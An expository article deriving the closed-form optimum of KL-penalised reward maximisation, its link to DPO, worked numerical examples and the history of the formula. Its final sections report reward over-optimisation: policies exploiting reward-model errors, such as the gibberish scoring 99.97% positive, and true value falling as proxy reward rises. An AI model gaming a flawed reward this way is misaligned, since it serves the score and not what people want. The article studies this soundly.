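# The closed-form solution to KL-penalised reward maximisation and its use in direct preference optimisation

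## What is being optimised when a language model is trained on human preferences?

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower goal, so that people like its answers better. In much of this fine-tuning, the goal is to earn a high score, called the reward, without moving far from a baseline model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions, measures how far the model has moved. This optimisation problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged in *Direct Preference Optimization* to derive a training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), that needs no separate scoring model.

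### The probability of a whole response

The text that goes in is the prompt, $x$, and the text that comes out is the response, $y$. Both are sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, depending on the prompt and on the response so far. Software draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of the whole response is therefore a product:

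$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),\qquad \log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The natural logarithms of the token probabilities are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09.

Practitioners nearly always work with the sum of the token log-probabilities, because the product of the probabilities soon becomes too small to handle. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $10^{-60}$ and a log-probability of about −139. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls such probabilities "astronomically small". They also shrink as the response gets longer, whatever its quality. Comparing two models on the same response avoids most of these problems, since the log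 of the ratio of their probabilities is the sum of the token-by-token differences in log-probability.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, so the language model is the policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a fixed baseline, usually a copy of the model from just before this phase of training. The reward, $r(x,y)$, is a number that scores a response to a prompt.

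### KL divergence and its direction

The KL divergence of a policy from the reference policy is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, over responses drawn from the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Suppose only two responses are possible, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. If a new policy gives A 99% and B 1%, its divergence from the reference policy is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64.

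If the two distributions are swapped, so that the reference policy gives A 99% and B 1% and the new policy splits evenly, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01), or 1.61. Raising B from 1% to 50% produces about two and a half times the divergence of lowering it from 50% to 1%. Lowering B to zero in the first case would produce a divergence of only log 2, about 0.69. The divergence is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a response to which the reference policy gives none.

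So the order of the two distributions matters, and KL is only loosely a "distance". Fine-tuning normally uses the order above, with the trained policy first, which the literature calls reverse KL. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that this order heavily penalises the trained policy for putting substantial probability on text to which the reference policy gave low probability. The opposite order would mainly penalise the trained policy for no longer producing text that the reference policy produces often.

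Nobody computes the sum exactly. With the 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, there are around $10^{113}$ possible responses of just 24 tokens. Practitioners instead estimate the divergence from samples, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains. The simplest way is to draw responses from the policy and average their log-ratios.

### From comparisons to rewards

One way to get a reward is to ask people to score responses directly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped them because two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted as training changed the texts they were rating. Asking labellers which response is best avoids the scale, but their choices must then be turned into a numerical reward.

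The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a reward, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the logistic function. If one response has a reward of 3 and the other a reward of 2, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that people will choose the first 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the log of the odds that people will choose the first response.

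Rewards of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%. Comparisons between responses to one prompt can determine only the differences between their rewards, not the overall level of the reward for that prompt, and DPO depends on this.

Bradley–Terry is a fairly strong assumption about people. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the model was originally used for matching players in games. They argue that its suitability for language models is less obvious, because only a small number of prompt–response pairs are ever compared with one another. Bradley–Terry also gives each response a single reward, so if two groups of people want different things, their disagreement looks the same as noise.

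### The stages of two-stage RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an example.

The preparatory step is supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote examples of good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy.

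The first of the two main stages fits a reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yields pairs (six from four responses, 36 from nine). The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one.

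The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the earlier example, 73% was the probability that one person favours a given response, and two people who each independently favour it with that probability agree only about 61% of the time. If all pairs of responses were alike, 73% agreement would correspond to a reward gap of about 1.6.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) nudges the policy towards responses that scored well. The objective is

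$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and, in the first term, also over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β sets how much reward must be gained to justify one unit of divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Doubling every reward and doubling β leaves the best policy unchanged, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. In token-level implementations, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty accumulates token by token.

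### What happens with reward alone

When β is zero, the objective is just the expected reward. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response to each prompt, or shares it among the highest if there is a tie. For example, if response A has reward 1 and response B has reward 2, a policy that chooses B with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $1+q$, which is largest at $q=1$. The maximum would still be at $q=1$ if B's reward were only slightly higher than A's.

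With the penalty, always choosing B is no longer the best policy. If the reference policy is even and β = 1, always choosing B gives an expected reward of 2 and a divergence of 0.69, for a net value of 1.31. Staying at the reference policy gives 1.5 with no divergence. Choosing B 70% of the time gives an expected reward of 1.7 and a divergence of 0.08, for a higher net value of 1.62.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the collapse would happen even with a perfect reward model. Even if the top response were the best thing to write, a model that could write nothing else would be a poor model of language. They partly concede that one good answer is enough for a translation or a summary, but reply that users can also see from a full distribution how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most likely output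 is often poor anyway.

The penalty contains two separate forces, which a little algebra pulls apart:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]+\beta H(\pi).$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi]$, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The first term on the right rewards text that is likely under the reference policy, and the second rewards variety. Both terms are needed. With only the first, the objective is again an average of scores, and the optimum is again a single response, though one more likely under the reference policy.

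Ziegler and colleagues tried removing the penalty for departing from the reference policy, using a positive-sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. The model responded to each of the sampled prompts with the same line of gibberish, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Adding an entropy bonus produced gibberish with slightly more variety. Both kinds of output scored 99.97% positive on average. A better classifier would presumably have given that line a lower score, but maximising reward alone tends to produce this kind of repetition across prompts.

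### The penalty from melodies to agents

The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used it to train neural networks that generated melodies or text codes for molecules. A network trained on existing tunes produced melodies that lacked structure, so they rewarded it for following rules of music theory. They didn't expect those rules to capture everything pleasant about music, so they included the KL term, which let the network keep what it had learned from real melodies. Listeners rated the results as more pleasing than those of the original network. Their objective, $\mathbb{E}[r]/c-\mathrm{KL}$, has the same maximiser as the modern one with β = c.

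Ziegler and colleagues extended KL-penalised reward maximisation to pretrained language models and to rewards learned from human preferences. They fixed the penalty coefficient β at 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For continuing stories in a given style, they instead chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it. The penalty was part of how this task was defined, because labellers judged only the style and the KL term was needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

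According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still include the penalty, typically with a small fixed β. But developers of reasoning models and of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) often drop it when a program can check the answer, as with mathematics problems or code. *GLM-5* (2026) reports removing it from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports measurements from a recipe for terminal agents that he helped develop. A small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe omitted it. He suggests that checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, and cites evidence that training on a model's own samples tends to keep it near its starting point even at β = 0.

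Researchers disagree about whether the penalty can be dropped. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that unconstrained training often ends in incoherent output, but also that the penalty can hold back progress. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained models to write database queries, and in a run without the penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. Another run used β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Its outputs stayed varied for longer, and its accuracy kept rising after the unpenalised run's had levelled off. This result comes from one model on one kind of task, and the more successful schedule still ended with no penalty. The exact solution of the objective divides the reward by β, so it describes only training that keeps the penalty on.

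## Which policy maximises reward minus a KL penalty, and why that one?

For any β above zero, a single policy scores higher on the penalised objective than every other policy. To find it, take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

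The total, $Z(x)$, is the normalising constant, or partition function. It is very hard to compute for a real language model because it sums over every possible response.

The optimal policy is easy to calculate when a prompt has few possible responses. Suppose there are three, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference policy and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the reweighted values are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.815 and 0.2 × e² = 1.478. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 2.793, gives the optimal policy's probabilities, which are about 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

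This policy has an expected reward of 1.350 and a divergence of 0.323, so its objective is 1.027. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.7 and no divergence, so its objective is 0.7. Always answering C would give the maximum reward of 2, but the divergence would be log(1/0.2) = 1.609, so at this β the objective would be 0.391, which is lower than the reference policy's.

### The derivation

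The objective averages over prompts. Assume an unrestricted policy class, which means that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, chosen separately for each prompt. A change on one prompt then has no effect on the others, so one can solve each prompt on its own and drop $x$ from the notation. Write $J(\pi)$ for the objective at one prompt:

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi)&=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]\\
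&=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big]\\
&=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line takes out a factor of −β. The third folds the reward into the logarithm, using the fact that $r/\beta=\log e^{r/\beta}$.

The last sum looks like the KL divergence of π from the denominator. But, as Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, points out, the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. In the example they add up to 2.793. Dividing by Z fixes this. By the definition of π*, the denominator equals $Z\,\pi^*(y)$, and log Z is the same for every response, so it comes out of the sum:

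$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{Z\,\pi^*(y)}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

This KL divergence measures the distance from π*, whereas the penalty measures the distance from the reference policy. The term β log Z depends on the reward, the reference policy and β, but not on π. So maximising the objective is the same as minimising the divergence from π*.

The last step is Gibbs' inequality: a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The proof uses the fact that $\log t\le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$. Summing over the responses to which π gives some probability,

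$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\;\le\;\sum_y\pi(y)\Big(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}-1\Big)=\sum_y\pi^*(y)-1\;\le\;0.$$

Equality holds only when π and π* agree on every response, so π* is the unique maximiser and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z. In the example, this is log 2.793 = 1.027, which equals the reward minus the penalty.

The identity also gives the exact shortfall of any other policy. Always answering C has a divergence from π* of log(1/0.529) = 0.64, so its objective value is 1.03 − 0.64 = 0.39. The reference policy has a divergence of 0.33, so its objective value is 1.03 − 0.33 = 0.70.

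### Why the probabilities settle where they do

The net reward of each response, $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, helps explain why π* is best. Moving a little probability from one response to another changes the objective by the amount moved times the difference in their net rewards.

At the reference policy, the net rewards equal the rewards, 0, 1 and 2, so moving one percentage point of probability from A to C raises the objective by about 0.02. As C becomes more likely, its log-ratio grows and its net reward falls, while the net reward of A rises. Once all the net rewards are equal, no further shift raises the objective. At π* with β = 1, they are 0 + 1.03 for A, 1 + 0.03 for B and 2 − 0.97 for C, all equal to β log Z = 1.03.

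So β log Z is also the threshold that a response's reward must exceed for the response to become more likely than it was under the reference policy. B's reward of 1 is above the reference policy's average of 0.7 but below the threshold of 1.027, so its probability falls from 0.3 to 0.292.

### Conditions for the proof

The identity $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ holds for any policy, including one that a neural network computes. Only the conclusion that π* is the maximiser requires an unrestricted policy class, since π* must be among the available policies. Rafailov and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix as "a general non-parametric policy class". If a network can't represent π*, the maximiser is whichever representable policy has the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$.

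Z must also be finite. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition explicitly in its statement of the classical theorem. The condition can fail when responses have no maximum length. Suppose that the reference policy ends its response with probability one half after each token, and that the reward is β for every token written. Responses of $n$ tokens then contribute $(e/2)^n$ to Z. This grows with $n$, so the sum diverges, and a policy can raise the objective without limit by writing longer responses. Capping either the length or the reward prevents this.

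A response with zero reference probability also has zero probability under π*, because zero times any finite exponential is zero. Adding a response D to the example with a reward of 100 and a reference probability of zero would therefore leave π* unchanged. If D's reference probability were instead one in a million, a reward of only 14.8 would give it half of the total probability at β = 1.

Many derivations rule out the zero case by assumption. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), which applies a related closed form to language models, assumes that the reference policy and the current sampling policy both give the response positive probability. A standard language model meets this condition in principle, because its output layer gives every token positive probability. But in practice, a response with a probability of $10^{-60}$ will never be sampled, so training cannot amplify it.

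### The effect of β

The same three responses give quite different policies at different values of β.

| β | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.429 | 0.315 | 0.256 | 0.827 | 0.013 | 0.763 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.915 | 1.306 |
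| → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.609 | 2 |

β sets how sharply a difference in reward changes the odds. From the formula, the odds of C against B are the reference odds, 0.2 to 0.3, multiplied by $e^{(2-1)/\beta}$. The multiplier is 1.22 at β = 5, 2.72 at β = 1 and 7.39 at β = 0.5. Z cancels from any such ratio.

As β goes to infinity, every multiplier goes to 1 and the optimal policy approaches the reference policy. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy concentrates all its probability on the highest-reward response. If several responses tie, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. At β = 0, the reference policy has no influence, so the optimal policy could even produce a response that the reference policy never does.

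As β decreases, the probability of B rises from 0.300 to a peak of about 0.322 near β = 2.2, then falls towards zero. B gains at first because its reward is higher than the policy's expected reward. The expected reward rises as the penalty weakens, and the peak comes when it equals the reward of B. After that, B loses probability to C.

When β is large, the gain in expected reward is roughly the variance of the reward under the reference policy, divided by β. The variance here is 0.61, so the estimate at β = 5 is 0.122, and the actual gain is 0.127. When a prompt's likely responses all have similar rewards, the gain is therefore small and the optimal policy stays close to the reference policy.

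### A fixed budget instead of a penalty

Another way to keep a policy close to the reference is to set a limit, or budget, on the divergence and get as much reward as possible within it:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon.$$

Maximising reward subject to a KL budget ε leads to the same family of policies. The standard method is to attach a multiplier β to the constraint and maximise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\beta(\varepsilon-\mathrm{KL})$. For a given β, this is the penalised objective plus the constant βε, so its maximiser is π*. The remaining step is to find the β at which the KL divergence of π* equals ε.

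In the example, a divergence budget of 0.323 corresponds to β = 1, and the highest expected reward within that budget is 1.350. No policy can exceed this because, at β = 1, every policy's expected reward minus its divergence is at most 1.027, so a policy with a divergence of at most 0.323 has an expected reward of at most 1.027 + 0.323 = 1.350. Once the budget reaches 1.609, the policy can always answer C, and the constraint no longer binds.

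For any β, the same argument gives an upper limit on reward of βε + β log Z. For the budget ε = 0.323, the limit is 1.47 at β = 0.5, 1.35 at β = 1 and 2.38 at β = 5. The right multiplier β minimises this limit. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) uses this method for control problems, where the user chooses ε and a standard numerical optimiser finds the multiplier.

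β is also the going rate of exchange between reward and divergence. At β = 1, a slightly larger budget buys about one unit of reward per unit of divergence. Moving from β = 1 to β = 0.5 raises the reward by 0.414 and the divergence by 0.593, which is 0.70 per unit, between the two rates.

If all the rewards double, a fixed KL budget gives the same policy as before, whereas a fixed β lets the policy move further from the reference. A budget is therefore easier to carry over between reward models with different scales, but a fixed β is simpler to run. Ziegler and colleagues used a practical version of the budget, adjusting β to steer the divergence towards a target. If the budget is an average over all prompts, the same β still applies to every prompt, and most of the divergence goes to the prompts where it raises reward the most.

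### Where the formula comes from

The form of π* is much older than language models. In statistical physics, a system at a fixed temperature is in a given state with a probability proportional to the exponential of minus its energy divided by the temperature. This is the Gibbs distribution. In π*, the reward plays the part of negative energy, β that of temperature, and the reference policy supplies the weights the responses start with. The name "partition function" comes from physics as well. (Physicists usually write β for one over the temperature, which is the opposite convention.)

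The optimisation result has a history of its own. The Donsker–Varadhan formula states that, for a function $h$ and a probability distribution $\nu$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[e^{h}\big]=\sup_{\rho}\big\{\mathbb{E}_\rho[h]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)\big\},$$

where "sup" is the highest value that any distribution ρ can approach. Set $h=r/\beta$ and $\nu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiply by β, and the result is the statement that the best objective is β log Z. According to Singh and colleagues, the case of finitely many outcomes appeared as an exercise in a 1959 book by Kullback. Donsker and Varadhan usually get the credit for the general version of 1976, and Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988. *Information from coincidences* (2026) calls it the Gibbs variational formula and describes the free energy, which here is −β log Z, as "energy minus entropy".

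Learning theorists use the same formula to bound a predictor's loss on new data. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), a tutorial on one family of these bounds, the goal is to find the distribution over predictors that minimises average training loss plus KL/λ. The solution is again a reweighted starting distribution, with loss in place of negative reward and 1/λ in place of β.

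Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* applies the idea to sequences of decisions. A system moves at random between states, and a controller can change the probabilities of the moves at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities. The optimal probability of a move is proportional to its uncontrolled probability times $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the lowest expected future cost from the state the move leads to. Substituting $z=e^{-v}$ makes the usual nonlinear equation for $v$ linear in $z$.

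His result carries over to text, with the tokens so far as the state. Let $Z(y_{\le t})$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's continuations of the first $t$ tokens. The optimal policy then chooses its next token with probability

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{Z(y_{\le t})}{Z(y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose that A and B begin with the same token and C begins with a different one. The reference policy starts with the shared token with probability 0.8, then continues to A with probability 0.625 and to B with probability 0.375. The average of $e^r$ after the shared token is 0.625 + 0.375 × 2.718 = 1.644. At β = 1, the optimal probability of the shared token is therefore 0.8 × 1.644/2.793 = 0.471, which is the sum of the 0.179 and 0.292 found earlier for A and B. So rewards that arrive only at the end of the response change the optimal probability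 of the first token.

Peters and colleagues limited divergence for a different reason. They worried that a policy that moved too far from its data would lose what it had learned from them and settle too early on a poor solution. Their reference distribution comes from the sampled data, often from the latest policy, so it can change after each update, whereas the reference policy in RLHF normally stays fixed. Over many updates, a moving reference can let the policy get much further from where it started. For example, with fixed rewards and one decision per prompt, two exact updates at β = 1, each measured from the previous policy, give the same result as one update at β = 0.5 measured from the starting policy.

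The experiments also illustrate how much a reweighting method depends on its starting policy. In a simulated table-tennis task, learning from a policy that succeeded about 24% of the time could stall at a success rate of about 39%. Better starting policies led to success rates of up to about 59%.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives the same exponential form from a KL budget, with β as the multiplier, and then trains a neural network to approximate it. The network learns to imitate actions that earlier policies took, giving more weight to those that turned out well. The weight is $\exp(A/\beta)$, where the advantage $A$ is how much better the action did than the average from that state. Subtracting the average doesn't change the exact formula, because Z cancels it. But the practical method drops Z, and without the subtraction, states where everything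 goes well would dominate the training. Peng and colleagues found the subtraction crucial. They also capped very large weights, and found that a fixed β worked well enough without searching for the right multiplier.

Rafailov and colleagues took the closed form from this line of work and cite Peng and colleagues for it.

### Is this really Bayesian inference?

Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalised objective is best understood as Bayesian inference, which multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of the evidence under each possibility and rescales the result to get a posterior. The formula for π* has the same structure, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood, π* as the posterior, and Z as the overall probability of the evidence. Training a network to approach π* is then variational inference, a standard technique for finding a tractable distribution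 close to a posterior.

Their appendix illustrates the evidence with a yes-or-no event, such as a text being inoffensive. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the optimal policy is exactly the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. This requires the rewards to be zero or negative, since a probability can't exceed 1.

The three-response example fits the test once we subtract 2 from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged. The rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the chances of passing are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. If we draw responses from the reference policy and keep each one with its chance of passing, about 38% survive, and 52.9% of those are C, as in π*. Setting β = 0.5 is like requiring every response to pass two independent tests of this kind.

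The Bayesian interpretation doesn't change training, because the objective and $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ differ only by a constant. Calling the reward "evidence" is also a matter of definition, since one can exponentiate any bounded reward and call the result a likelihood, whether or not any event has that probability. In an ordinary Bayesian update, the data and the model determine the likelihood, but here a developer chooses β, usually by trying several values. Singh and colleagues call the posterior "generalized" when an arbitrary loss replaces the log-likelihood, which seems a fairer description.

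The Bayesian reading separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Training can fail because the target is wrong or because the network ends up far from it, and the two failures need different remedies. The separation also makes it easy to consider other targets. For example, one can ban a response by setting its probability to zero and rescaling the rest. Banning A in the example gives B a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4, which no finite reward could achieve exactly. One can also approximate a target without reinforcement learning, for example by filtering samples or minimising a different divergence.

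Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework. They cite two pieces of evidence: policies trained on reward alone collapse, and some methods that minimise a divergence to a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. The collapse is weaker evidence than it was in 2022, because developers now often train reasoning models without the KL penalty.

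Their claim that the penalty preserves fluency and diversity is also better supported for π* than for trained models. Suppose a policy omits a set of responses that have a combined probability of 5% under π*, and is proportional to π* on the rest. Its objective is only 0.051β below the maximum. A trained policy can therefore come close to the maximum and still lose rare kinds of response.

Korbak and colleagues also note that they could not explain why expected reward in earlier RLHF experiments grew roughly in line with the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The closed form partly explains this. For large β, the gain in reward is about the variance divided by β, and the divergence is about the variance divided by 2β², so the gain is about the square root of twice the product of the variance and the divergence. In the example, this predicts a gain of 0.63 at β = 1, where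 the actual gain is 0.65. But the formula applies to optimal policies at different values of β, whereas the experiments followed policies during training, which need not be optimal for any β.

In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) writes that RLHF implements conditioning "in the limit", because the distribution that maximises the objective is a posterior. He distinguishes this from the stronger hypothesis that the models RLHF produces in practice are best seen as conditional models. The derivation of π* proves the first claim, but the second is an empirical question about how close training gets to π*.

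He also values the prior as a safety constraint, because nobody can be sure of having the right reward, and text written by people carries a lot of information about what people want. He describes alignment as a series of updates in which the posterior from one phase becomes the prior for the next. This matches the closed form when the updates are exact, since updates with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ then multiply the original probabilities by $e^{r_1/\beta_1+r_2/\beta_2}$ in either order. Real training phases only approximate their targets, so their order can still matter.

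## Does the KL penalty protect against a faulty reward?

A reward model only approximates what people want, and the formula for π* treats its mistakes the same way as its correct scores. A reward gap of Δr between two responses multiplies their reference odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward model wrongly scores one 0.5 higher. At β = 0.1, this error multiplies the odds of the overrated response by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference policy gives that response a probability of 1% and the other 99%, the optimal policy raises the 1% to 60%. At β = 1, it would raise it to only 1.6%.

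The KL penalty holds back responses that are rare under the reference policy, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their rarity. A response that is ten times rarer than another needs 2.3β more reward to be equally likely under the optimal policy, which is only 0.23 at β = 0.1.

Suppose that the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C in the earlier example are also their true values. Now add a response D, which has a true value of 0 but receives a reward of 4 from the reward model. The reference policy produces D once in a thousand times, and the probabilities of the other responses are slightly lower so that the total is still 1.

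| β | π*(D) | KL from reference | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0.001 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.36 | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.180 | 1.52 | 2.17 | 1.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.936 | 6.32 | 3.87 | 0.13 |

As β decreases, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true value peaks at about 1.51 near β = 0.6 and then falls well below the reference policy's. Each row shows the exact optimum for its β, so better training would not help. A large enough β does help, but finding it requires some measure of true value.

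### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies, either with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

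Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and vary with the proxy's size and training data. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient.) By these formulas, the best-of-n gain falls to zero at four times the divergence where it peaks, and the reinforcement learning gain at about 7.4 times. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, and the authors doubt that it holds there.

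Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, policies reached a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but no measurably higher gold reward. Like early stopping, the penalty changed where a run ended up on the curve of gold reward against divergence without measurably changing the curve itself. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

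*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports more favourable results for the penalty. In its experiments on Pythia models, well-tuned KL-penalised training stayed stable, while training with only an entropy bonus over-optimised severely at 2.8 billion parameters. The 1-billion and 6.9-billion models reached similar divergences without immediate collapse, so the amount of divergence did not reliably predict the damage.

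The basic pattern has held up in later work, including for models trained with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement learning formula to those models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and examines how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

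They also tested an approximation of π* that didn't involve reinforcement learning. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from the reference policy and reweighted them by the exponential of the proxy reward. The peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For their smallest proxy, with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.1% of the variation, compared with 98.8% for $\log M$ and 79.5% for $\sqrt{M}$, though $\log M$ fitted significantly worse for the larger proxies.

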